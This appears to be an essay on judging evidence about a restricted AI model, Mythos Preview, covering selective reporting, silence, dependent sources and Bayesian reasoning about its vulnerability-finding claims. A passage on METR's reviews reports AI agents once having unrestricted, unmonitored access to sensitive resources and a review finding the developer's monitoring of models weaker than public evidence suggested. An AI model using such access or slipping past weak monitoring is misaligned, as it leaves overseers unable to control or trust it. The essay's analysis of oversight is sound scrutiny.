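The company could make a much stronger case by showing more successes. With an ordinary model, it would have 20 successes to show only about 0.1% of the time, so 20 hand-picked successes would favour a leap in capability by roughly 1,000 to 1. Readers therefore need to know how many partners the company had to choose from.

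In its first update on Project Glasswing, on 22 May, Anthropic reported that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws. If that is true, it can't be the result of picking the best examples, because it covers most of the partners. Anthropic also reported that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, including Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had found 2,000. Several partners out of 50 could simply be the best examples, so this claim is much more like the company's six.

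### The highlight reel

In mid-April Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview flagged sound code as vulnerable, and argued that nobody could tell whether the flaws Anthropic had publicized were typical without that figure.

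Selective reporting weakens some claims more than others. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is real no matter how many unremarkable runs Anthropic left out. But highlights are poor evidence of how often the model succeeds or how much work its reports create for the people who check them.

Schneier and Lie also pointed out that Anthropic and its partners had mostly searched popular software, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, so Mythos Preview might do much worse on medical devices or industrial control systems, at least without an expert to guide it. A hospital shouldn't assume that results on Firefox carry over to its infusion pumps. One reader commented under the essay that such software is usually so insecure that nobody would need such a strong model to break it.

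Anthropic could safely describe only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, fewer than 1% of the total. What the public saw therefore depended partly on how quickly maintainers worked, which has little to do with how good the model is, though it may favour flaws that are easy to fix. It also depended on Anthropic, which chose three "particularly interesting" flaws to describe at length, much as it chose its six partners.

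Carlini and colleagues called the published flaws a lower bound on what would emerge over the following months. That was a fair statement about the number of flaws, but the unpublished 99% could easily be less impressive on average.

Anthropic also chose to publish a test whose totals cover every run, which left it much less room to choose which results to report. It regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash each run causes on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and a handful at grades 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs (grade 5). If the two models had been equally likely to reach grade 5, the chance of all ten successes going to Mythos Preview would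 have been 1 in 1,024.

The famous figure of 181 Firefox exploits needs more care because it counts successful attempts, nearly all of which used the same two flaws. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by the very hostile security blogger flyingpenguin, traces the figure to the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic published about the model. The model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

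Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card, but most people heard only the count, which sounds like 181 different ways into Firefox. The blogger went too far in concluding that the model's whole advantage over its predecessor was "bupkis", because Mythos Preview also came out far ahead in the later test on 41 Chrome flaws, where using the same flaw twice earned no extra credit.

### From 89% to 62%

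The 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by April raise a similar problem. The contractors agreed exactly with the severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this result held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

That would be a reasonable estimate if the 198 were a random sample. But Anthropic's practice was to have another copy of Mythos Preview discard the reports it judged false or unimportant, then send the most severe remaining bugs to human reviewers. The model may well have rated those bugs more accurately than the rest.

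On 22 May, Anthropic published a larger sample, with figures from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only flaws rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside firms or, in a few cases, by Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
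| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had reviewed | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 |

If reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of these flaws as high or critical, they can't have agreed exactly with the model's rating more often than that. The samples aren't quite comparable, because the April reports may have included flaws the model had rated medium or low. Still, a reader who applied April's 89% to the whole scan would have expected about 5,500 serious flaws, compared with about 3,900 based on the May figures.

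Even 3,900 may be too high. That figure depends on the 4,450 unassessed flaws being similar to the assessed ones, and reviewers may have started with the most promising. But if all 4,450 turned out to be worthless, 1,094 confirmed serious flaws would remain.

In the May figures, about 9% of the assessed reports were wrong, which also partly answers Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. Most of the flaws Anthropic described in April were memory errors. For these, a standard tool can confirm a crash automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet encountered a false alarm in FFmpeg. But Schneier and Lie had asked about the model's *unfiltered* output, and Anthropic's figures don't cover the reports the model discarded before a human saw them.

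### Forgetting what is missing

People often fail to account for selection even when they know about it. In "What You See Is All There Is" (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the numbers that fitted the guess and held back the rest.

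Someone who saw 130, guessed "above" and was then shown only 110 and 150 could work out that the three missing numbers were each 50, 70 or 90. The visible numbers average 130, but the best estimate of the overall average is 100, because the missing ones average about 70. Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many never thought of the missing numbers. The mistake was also more common when the calculation was harder.

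AI developers can produce the same situation by testing in private. In "The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few large companies could enter many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but the number of versions is a matter of record rather than judgement.

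Luck alone can make the best of 27 versions look good. If all 27 were equally good, and chance typically moved each score 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but they wouldn't correct for the developer having chosen the version that happened to suit this website.

Anyone could run Llama 4 on other tests once Meta released it. With a restricted model, outsiders may never learn how many versions, prompts or benchmarks the developer tried before it got the result it published.

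### When no news is bad news

A speaker who withholds information also gives the audience evidence. In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should take a seller's silence about quality as a sign of low quality, and under ideal conditions as a sign of the lowest possible quality.

Suppose models' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers can prove their model's score for free but can't lie about it. If buyers assumed that models with undisclosed scores averaged 50, every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing it. The remaining scores would then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developer of the worst model has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

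Silence reliably signals bad news only if the audience knows that the speaker has the information, and the speaker is free to disclose it, can prove it without expense or difficulty, and wants the audience to think as well of the product as possible. Early testimony about Mythos Preview met hardly any of these conditions. Details of an unpatched flaw could help attackers, and until mid-May the partners' contracts limited what they could share. A partner might also prefer not to announce that the model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in its own software, even though this would be strong evidence of the model's ability.

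An embargo can make a partner's silence almost uninformative. Suppose a partner that is free to speak would announce a striking success 90% of the time, and would otherwise say nothing. Its silence is then one-tenth as likely after a success as without one, so a reader who thought a success 50% likely should lower that estimate to 9%. But if there is a 90% chance that a contract or an embargo forbids the partner to speak, it will be silent 91% of the time even after a success, and the reader should lower the estimate only to 48%.

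Outsiders could infer more from the partners' silence once Anthropic relaxed the limits on sharing. But many flaws were still unpatched, so a partner could have good reasons to say little about them.

Most people read too little into silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate.

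If unravelling worked, players would reveal every number except perhaps 1. In practice, they revealed the high numbers and often hid the low ones. The guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players who hid low numbers expected this, and were right on average, so silence was a sensible choice for many of them. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. Outsiders seldom get this feedback about restricted models, because most withheld results are never released.

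### Would we have heard by now?

The argument from unravelling is about one speaker who chooses to say nothing. Often, though, people infer that something didn't happen because nobody has reported it. If a large earthquake had hit Lisbon yesterday, most Europeans would know by now, so a European who has heard nothing can be confident that there wasn't one.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this reasoning in "If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now" (2011). He argues that it works only if some people would reliably find out and report the fact, they have had enough time to do so, and their report is likely to reach the person drawing the conclusion. A European who has heard nothing for a day has good reason to think there was no earthquake in Lisbon that day, but almost no reason to think there was no secret merger.

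In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, noted that no one had publicly reported automating any key domain with Opus 4.6. It counted this as evidence that the model couldn't do it. This is fairly good evidence, because the public could use Opus 4.6, and anyone who had automated a whole field with it would have had a strong reason to announce it.

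The same argument was much weaker for Mythos Preview in April. On 17 April a reader signing as "K.S" commented under Schneier and Lie's essay that there was no flood of critical CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) getting patched. K.S concluded that there was "no evidence to support claims about Mythos capability" and that most of the announcement was marketing.

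Only ten days had passed, and under Anthropic's 135-day limit, the details of a flaw reported on 7 April might not appear until 20 August. Even by 22 May, the scan of open-source software had led to only 65 public advisories for serious flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some overworked maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Others fixed flaws without issuing an advisory.

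Even if Mythos Preview was a leap, there was perhaps a 90% chance that a casual observer would have seen no flood of CVEs by 17 April. If it wasn't, the chance was perhaps 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.93, which lowers a 50% probability of a leap to 48%. K.S was right that a flood would have been evidence of a leap, but wrong to treat its absence so soon as more than weak evidence against one.

The flyingpenguin blogger had made a similar argument on the sixth day of the programme, when no partner had yet confirmed a specific finding. The blogger called the silence of Microsoft's security chief "the loudest data point" against the launch. But Microsoft would hardly have named an unpatched hole in Windows in a launch-day quotation, even if the model had found one. Partners such as Mozilla later described specific findings.

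By June the blogger flyingpenguin had a better argument. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to put off any decision that depended on the claims about Mythos until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised public report was due. A promised date makes later silence much more informative, because everyone knows when the report should have appeared. But anyone with vulnerable software would have lost weeks by following this advice, and Anthropic's May update had already given them a good deal of information to act on.

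### The flood arrives

In June Epoch AI published a count of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing, because a flaw often enters the CVE catalogue some time after its discovery.

K.S's complaint about the missing flood therefore came in a month when CVEs from these organisations more than doubled. People reading security news in mid-April could not easily have seen this increase, which only became clear from a systematic count after the month ended.

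The count refutes the complaint, but it doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding flaws, because Anthropic's free credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme had also increased spending on the search.

As a rough estimate, a rise this large might be 80% likely if the model was far better at finding flaws, but only 5% likely if it wasn't and companies had searched no harder than in 2025. That likelihood ratio of 16 would raise a reader's confidence that the model was far better from 50% to 94%. But with so much extra money going into the search, ordinary models might have produced the same rise half the time. The ratio would then be only 1.6, which would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 62%.

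The timing of the rise is another reason for caution. Most partners had barely three weeks with the model in April, and serious flaws take time to check and patch. Some of that month's increase probably came from other AI tools, or from partners who had received access earlier. To separate the model's effect from the effect of spending, researchers would need to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget and count the flaws each found.

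### What METR saw

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows an unusual check on what a company chooses to publish, because outside reviewers read a version that the public couldn't. The public version contained many embarrassing admissions, but Anthropic could still choose which ones to make. It disclosed, for example, that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents had once had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures reassuring only if Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst.

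One difference between the public and private versions was in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's own research. The public version said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. "Not yet" 2 is accurate for any figure from 1.2 to 1.97, and many readers will have imagined something closer to 1.2.

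In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a wider study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The reviewers explain that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

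Those redactions don't necessarily cover the worst possible news, because a company has reason to hide useful research methods from its rivals whether or not they also make it look dangerous. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Enke's participants could correct their estimates because they could work out what was missing, and a list like METR's lets readers make a similar correction.

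METR's review of 20 October dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review.

A veto is most worrying when outsiders don't know how many reviews a developer has commissioned. If a reviewer finds the risk low 90% of the time when it is low and 20% of the time when it isn't, a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the developer hired three such reviewers without disclosing it and published only the most favourable review, it would have a favourable verdict to publish 49% of the time even when the risk wasn't low, and the ratio would fall to about 2.

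Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A developer seeking a favorable review would be unlikely to choose this one, in which the reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

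Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had assumed that the withheld examples were much like the published ones would have trusted the monitoring too much.

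## When several reports count as one

The results from the journalist's six randomly chosen partners multiplied the odds of a leap by 729 only because they were independent. If all six partners had judged the model from the same demonstration, the last five might have added almost nothing. An outsider who reads a dozen reports about a restricted model therefore has to work out how many separate pieces of evidence they contain.

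Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, showed how powerful independent witnesses can be in his reply to Hume on miracles in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837). He put the odds against a dead man's returning to life at 200 billion to 1 and imagined six independent witnesses, each right 99 times in 100. All six would be wrong only once in a trillion times, so Babbage concluded that they could outweigh those odds. Bayes' rule gives much the same answer. Each witness multiplies the odds in favour of the miracle by 99, so six bring them to nearly 5 to 1. But if five of the six had repeated what the first one told them, the odds would still be about 2 billion to 1 against it.

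Good witnesses tend to agree because they describe the same event, so one report usually helps us predict the next. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true or false, one report no longer helps us predict whether we will get the other.

For any two reports,

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first.

The second report's likelihood ratio, given the first, equals its ordinary ratio only when the reports are conditionally independent. Suppose Erin is as reliable about the office lift as Anna, whose warning has a ratio of 30. If their mistakes were unrelated, their two warnings would have a combined ratio of 900 and would raise the probability of a breakdown from 10% to 99%. But Anna's false warnings come from misreading a cleaner's sign that Erin also walks past, though the two have never discussed the lift. Suppose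 that on mornings when Anna misreads the sign, Erin misreads it half the time. Erin warns people on 60% of the mornings when the lift is broken, so her warning, given Anna's, has a ratio of 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. It raises the probability of a breakdown only from 77% to 80%.

### Followers who add something

Goldman's example of a useless extra witness is a guru's devoted follower, who would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right. Once we know what the guru thinks, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence, no matter how many such followers agree.

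David Coady (a different philosopher from C.A.J. Coady) objected in "When Experts Disagree" (2006) that even a follower like this can provide evidence, because he chose whom to follow. Suppose a novice thinks a security researcher is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time. The researcher's opinion on an evenly balanced question is then 70% likely to be right. Now the novice learns that an experienced engineer, who hasn't looked at the question himself, trusts this researcher, and that he trusts 80% of real experts but only 20% of frauds. The researcher is now 80% likely to be an expert, which raises the chance that her opinion is right to 82%.

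This kind of support has a limit. More engineers with good judgement could make the novice almost sure that the researcher is an expert, but her opinion would still be at most 90% likely to be right. If the novice already knew the researcher was an expert, the engineers' trust in her would not make her opinion any more likely to be right.

Jennifer Lackey, in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), points out that most real followers watch for signs that the speaker is wrong and would refuse to repeat something that clashed with what they knew. Suppose a follower would accept 90% of a leader's true claims but only 45% of her false ones. The follower is then twice as likely to agree if a claim is true than if it is false, even though the claim came entirely from the leader. Such a follower's agreement can raise the novice's confidence above 90%, because the follower may catch an expert's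 mistake.

A report that repeats an earlier one carries extra weight when the person repeating the claim would have been less likely to do so if it were false. Someone who shares a headline without reading the article can't have noticed an error in it.

### What eleven partners are worth

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler calculated how much dependence costs in "Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources" (1985). Their formula applies to numerical estimates. Suppose *n* companies each estimate how much faster a model finds bugs than their old tools did, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two companies' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the companies all make the same error. The *n* estimates are then worth as much as

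*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Eleven estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 11 divided by 6, or about 1.8.

Each company's error can be split into a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. Averaging many estimates cancels out the separate parts but leaves the shared one. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance, the usual measure of how widely the errors spread. Averaging two independent estimates also halves the variance, so no number of these companies can be worth more than two independent ones. For a correlation of *ρ*, the limit is 1/*ρ* independent companies.

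| Correlation between errors | 11 reports are worth | 50 reports are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An outsider with eleven reports whose errors are correlated at 0.5 would therefore learn more from one extra report with unrelated errors than from fifty more of the same kind.

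The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and average out to zero, that all the companies are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. It also assumes that the reader knows the correlation and had little information beforehand. Real companies don't fit these assumptions exactly. If they all tend to flatter the developer, for instance, their errors don't average out to zero, and more reports will only make readers more confident in an inflated figure.

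Under the same assumptions, the formula also gives a combined likelihood ratio when all the companies give the same estimate. Suppose each estimate alone has a ratio of 3 in favour of a leap. Eleven independent estimates would have a combined ratio of about 177,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 1.83, or about 7.5, which would raise a 5% probability of a leap to 28%.

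### Agreement without contact

Anna and Erin showed that people can make related mistakes without influencing each other. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann study this problem in "Independent Opinions?" (2013). They start from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which states that if the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that the judgments of voters who never meet still have common causes. The voters may have read the same misleading document, or share an assumption that everyone in their profession learned as a student.

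A companion paper, "Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises" (2013), shows that as the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth. Suppose hundreds of engineers watch one demonstration of a model. There is a 90% chance that the demonstration is representative, in which case each engineer has an 80% chance of judging the model correctly. If it is misleading, each has only a 30% chance. A single engineer is therefore right 75% of the time, and the majority of a huge crowd is right 90% of the time. Adding more engineers would not improve on that, because they would all be judging the same demonstration.

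Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied sources aren't always better than a single source. They imagine a reader who doesn't know whether each source is perfectly reliable or answers at random. If one source gives the same answer in two separate tests, that is some evidence that it isn't answering at random.

Suppose a testing laboratory has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable laboratory reports success 20% of the time whatever the truth. One report of success has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two reports from different laboratories have a combined ratio of about 5.1, but two from the same laboratory have a ratio of 7.25. An unreliable laboratory would report success twice in a row only 4% of the time, so the second success makes the first more credible.

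This exception holds only if the unreliable laboratory makes a fresh guess each time. A laboratory with a faulty program will repeat its mistake, so its second report adds nothing. The exception also disappears for sources that tend to say yes. If an unreliable laboratory reports success 80% of the time, two reports have a ratio of 1.4 when they come from one laboratory and 1.7 when they come from different laboratories. Companies with a commercial reason to praise a model are more like these sources, so outsiders should usually prefer reports from different sources.

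### The launch partners

People who believed Anthropic in April often pointed to the number of companies that agreed with it. Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that if the major security firms were "all saying that what you have is real", he believed it was real. A commenter he quoted saw no reason for rivals like Google and Microsoft to lie, and thought that accusing Anthropic of lying meant accusing the whole industry of a conspiracy.

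That is a reasonable argument about sincerity, although Google and Microsoft weren't purely competitors. According to Anthropic's announcement, participants could run Mythos Preview on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so three of the eleven partners also distributed the model.

But the partners could all have been sincere and still made the same mistake. Anthropic gave them the same model and free credits to run it, and most outsiders read their opinions in the same announcement. If each partner compared a model it could run almost without limit with older tools it had used sparingly, they would all have seen a dramatic improvement, even if much of it came from the extra computing.

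Suppose a partner would praise the model as a leap 90% of the time if it was one, and 30% of the time if it wasn't, 10% out of self-interest and 20% through an honest mistake. The praise then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If we accept the argument that rivals wouldn't lie, the 10% drops out and the ratio rises to 4.5. Praise from a second honest partner would multiply the ratio by another 4.5 if the two partners' mistakes were unrelated. If whatever misled the first partner would mislead the second 80% of the time, the second partner's praise would multiply it by only about 1.1.

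How independent the partners' reports are depends on the claim. According to Anthropic, many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. They had their own engineers and their own code, so their reports of real flaws in that code are largely independent. If Cisco's engineers had mistaken a harmless oddity for a vulnerability, JPMorganChase's engineers would have been no more likely to do the same. Together, these reports are good evidence that the model finds real flaws in many kinds of software. They are much weaker evidence that it finds more flaws than a public model would on the same budget, because the partners could all be wrong about that for the same reason.

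Some believers looked for evidence beyond the announcement. The software developer Simon Willison, who thought Anthropic's caution justified, describes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) how he checked the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. He found a fix dated 25 March in OpenBSD's list of corrections, then traced it through the project's records to a new line among code up to 27 years old. OpenBSD's records would show this even if Anthropic had never mentioned the flaw. They confirm that the flaw was real and old, but can't show whether a cheaper model would have found it.

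Willison also quoted two maintainers who had been talking about AI bug reports before Anthropic's announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that such reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Stenberg described a similar change at curl. Because neither was reacting to the announcement, their accounts add new evidence. But they were talking about AI tools in general, and their experience fits the sceptics' view that public models were already good at finding flaws. Some of the good reports could also have come from Anthropic, which had been running Mythos Preview on open-source code for several weeks, so the accounts may not be entirely separate from its evidence.

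### One experiment and five sceptics

The sceptics also shared a source. At least five writers cited AISLE's experiment against Anthropic's claims. In that experiment, cheap models recognised flaws in code that AISLE had already isolated for them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of the first to use AISLE's experiment. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published a day after the announcement, gave the performance of open-weight models as the second reason. Newport drew on Marcus's essay. Bruce Schneier discussed the experiment in his April post on Schneier on Security and again in May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* The investor Tomasz Tunguz repeated the result, and part of AISLE's title, in *The Jagged Frontier of AI Security*. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited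 an unnamed "independent analysis" that is almost certainly AISLE's.

| Writer | How the writer described the result | What else the writer relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Open-weight models can do "a fair amount" of what Mythos can, "in a simplified preparation" | The Firefox test had a browser protection switched off; the gain over recent models looked incremental |
| Newport | Small models found the same issues | The same Firefox objection, a benchmark and earlier work on AI hacking |
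| Schneier, April | AISLE could "replicate the vulnerabilities" with older, cheaper models | His own view that writing exploits is harder than finding flaws |
| Schneier, May | AISLE reproduced Anthropic's published results | AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was comparable |
| Tunguz | All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw | Another AISLE test, on false alarms |
| *Against credulous AI hype* | Small models found "many of the same vulnerabilities" | The fall in Firefox successes once Anthropic removed two flaws |

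Three of the four findings in Newport's article rest on one experiment, by AISLE. Besides the objection about Firefox, he lists that experiment, the statement by Hugging Face's chief executive, and Schneier's remark that nobody needs Mythos to find the flaws it found. The executive was quoting AISLE, as Newport's reader pointed out, and Schneier's April post cites AISLE's experiment as its evidence on this point.

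AISLE's first experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raised a reader from 30% to about 40% confidence that public models could have found the flaws on their own. If the reader then met all five sceptics and counted each as a separate experiment, the combined ratio would be about 10 and the reader's confidence would rise to 82%, even though AISLE had done no further work.

Coady and Lackey might reply that Schneier isn't a mindless follower. He knows the security industry well, so his taking AISLE seriously is evidence that the company is competent. But hardly anyone had questioned that. The dispute was about whether recognising a flaw in an isolated function shows that a model could find it in a whole operating system. Schneier could have made his testimony stronger evidence on that question by explaining why the isolation didn't matter, but his summaries don't mention the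 isolation.

Fort had acknowledged the experiment's limits. The summaries by Schneier and the forum post sound stronger than his own, and a reader who saw only them could easily conclude that the cheap models had searched for the flaws. Marcus kept the qualification with the phrase "in a simplified preparation." Mowshowitz records that when Marcus shared Fort's result on social media and asked whether Anthropic had forgotten to run a control, another user explained that AISLE had told the models where to look, and Marcus thanked him for the clarification.

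Repetition can make an objection look like support. Mowshowitz quotes Paul Calcraft, who had posted a refutation of the claim about the eight models. Calcraft complained that 80% of the people sharing his post hadn't read past its first line and so were spreading the claim he was refuting.

The May essay contains a second line of evidence, a result from AISI. AISI used its own staff and tests, and GPT-5.5 wasn't among the models in AISLE's experiment, so an error by AISLE wouldn't affect AISI's result. But AISI compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, not the stronger April version.

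The sceptics' sources also had less visible connections. When it launched, AISLE (2025) listed senior figures at Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft among its personal investors. It is therefore a mistake to treat Hugging Face and AISLE as unconnected, or Google and AISLE as opponents, though the investments don't show that anybody repeated AISLE's findings to help an investment.

### A testimonial that came home

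Praise for a company can circle back to the company itself. AISLE's homepage, *AI That Secures the World's Critical Software*, has a section on what security leaders think of AISLE. Text there, under Schneier's name and photograph, credits the company with finding 13 of the 14 vulnerabilities recorded in 2025 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and calls this "a historically unusual concentration for any single research team".

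Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, wrote those words in a company blog post, *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026). On 18 February, Schneier quoted the passage on his own blog, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), and said he agreed with the title of Fort's post. AISLE then presented the passage as Schneier's testimonial.

Schneier did endorse the post, so his name adds some support, but a visitor who reads Fort's article and then the homepage has read the same sentence by him twice. The number of flaws is better supported than the testimonial. Fort quotes a public statement by OpenSSL's chief technology officer that AISLE had reported all twelve flaws fixed in the January release, and OpenSSL had to examine each report before it could fix the flaws.

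### Do people notice?

In "The Illusion of Consensus" (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether readers spot this kind of repetition. Participants read several short news articles, most of which took the same side on a question. The articles on that side drew on different original sources for some participants and on a single source for others. The two groups were about equally confident in the majority's conclusion. This held even when participants had just said that several independent sources are more believable than one source repeated.

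Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes suspected that readers in the first group weren't sure the different sources were independent, since two economists with different names might still have used the same data. In "Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus" (2022), they found the illusion again when independence was unclear. When they made it obvious that the data were independent, participants gave more weight to the several sources than to the repeated one.

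These results suggest that people give too little weight to independent evidence and too much to repetition, and that writers can help by stating where each piece of evidence came from. Newport's readers saw a list of four findings with no indication that three had the same origin. One reader noticed part of the problem, but only after following the links.

### Questions that reveal dependence

The following questions need no technical skill, though some take patience.

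- Who ran the test? A reader can follow each report back until it reaches someone who used the model or examined the code. If two trails end at the same person, they lead to one piece of evidence.
- Do the reports share unusual wording, or better still a mistake? Two people who see the same event will agree about many facts, but they seldom choose the same phrases. Teachers suspect copying when two pupils give the same strange wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies here.
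- Which report came first? Kroah-Hartman made his remarks before 7 April, so he can't have been repeating Anthropic's announcement.
- What would this person have done if the first report had been wrong? Chase Brower, who fed a cheap model the repaired FreeBSD code, was prepared to find a fault in AISLE's experiment and did. If his test had gone well, his agreement would have been worth more than that of all the people who only passed the result on.
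- What single mistake would make all the reports wrong? For the launch partners, it might be comparing a lavish free trial with an older tool on a small budget. For the sceptics, it was treating the recognition of an isolated flaw as if it were a search. The most useful extra report is one that would survive the mistake. The later test on 41 Chrome flaws gave every model the same harness and the same limit on turns, so a difference in budgets can't easily explain Mythos Preview's lead in it. Semgrep gave its models whole files instead of chosen functions, so its results don't depend on AISLE's hints.

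## Pseudonymous accounts, leaks and unnamed sources

An outsider can't identify who ran a test if the only source they can find is an account called kalomaze or a person "familiar with the matter". Four kinds of source create this problem. An anonymous speaker gives no name, or one invented for the occasion. A lasting pseudonym is an invented name that a writer keeps long enough to build a record. A leaked document may have a known author but often reaches the public through someone who stays hidden. And a journalist may vouch for a source whose name she knows but won't print.

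| Source | What the outsider loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous speaker | Credentials, known interests, a record, and anyone to hold responsible | Details to check; freedom to criticise |
| Lasting pseudonym | Credentials, known interests, and most penalties for being wrong | A record, and a reputation the writer wants to keep; freedom to criticise |
| Leaked document | Often the leaker's name and motive, and the document's context | The author's own words, and traces of where they came from |
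| Source vouched for by a journalist | The name, and usually much of the motive | The journalist's checks and the outlet's reputation |

### Why a name matters

Sanford Goldberg (2013) argues in *Anonymous Assertions* that hiding a speaker's name makes a claim less worthy of belief.

1. Everyone who can speak a language knows that people should assert only what they have the knowledge or evidence to back up.
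2. People keep to this rule partly because breaking it can cost them trust, friends or a job.
3. An anonymous speaker escapes these penalties, and both speaker and hearer know it.
4. So hearers have a general reason to doubt anonymous claims.

Hearers also have less evidence for judging the speaker. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions can at least see whether he looks confused or drunk. Goldberg concludes that two equally well-informed people could receive the same claim from the same person, and only the one who met the speaker face to face might be justified in believing it.

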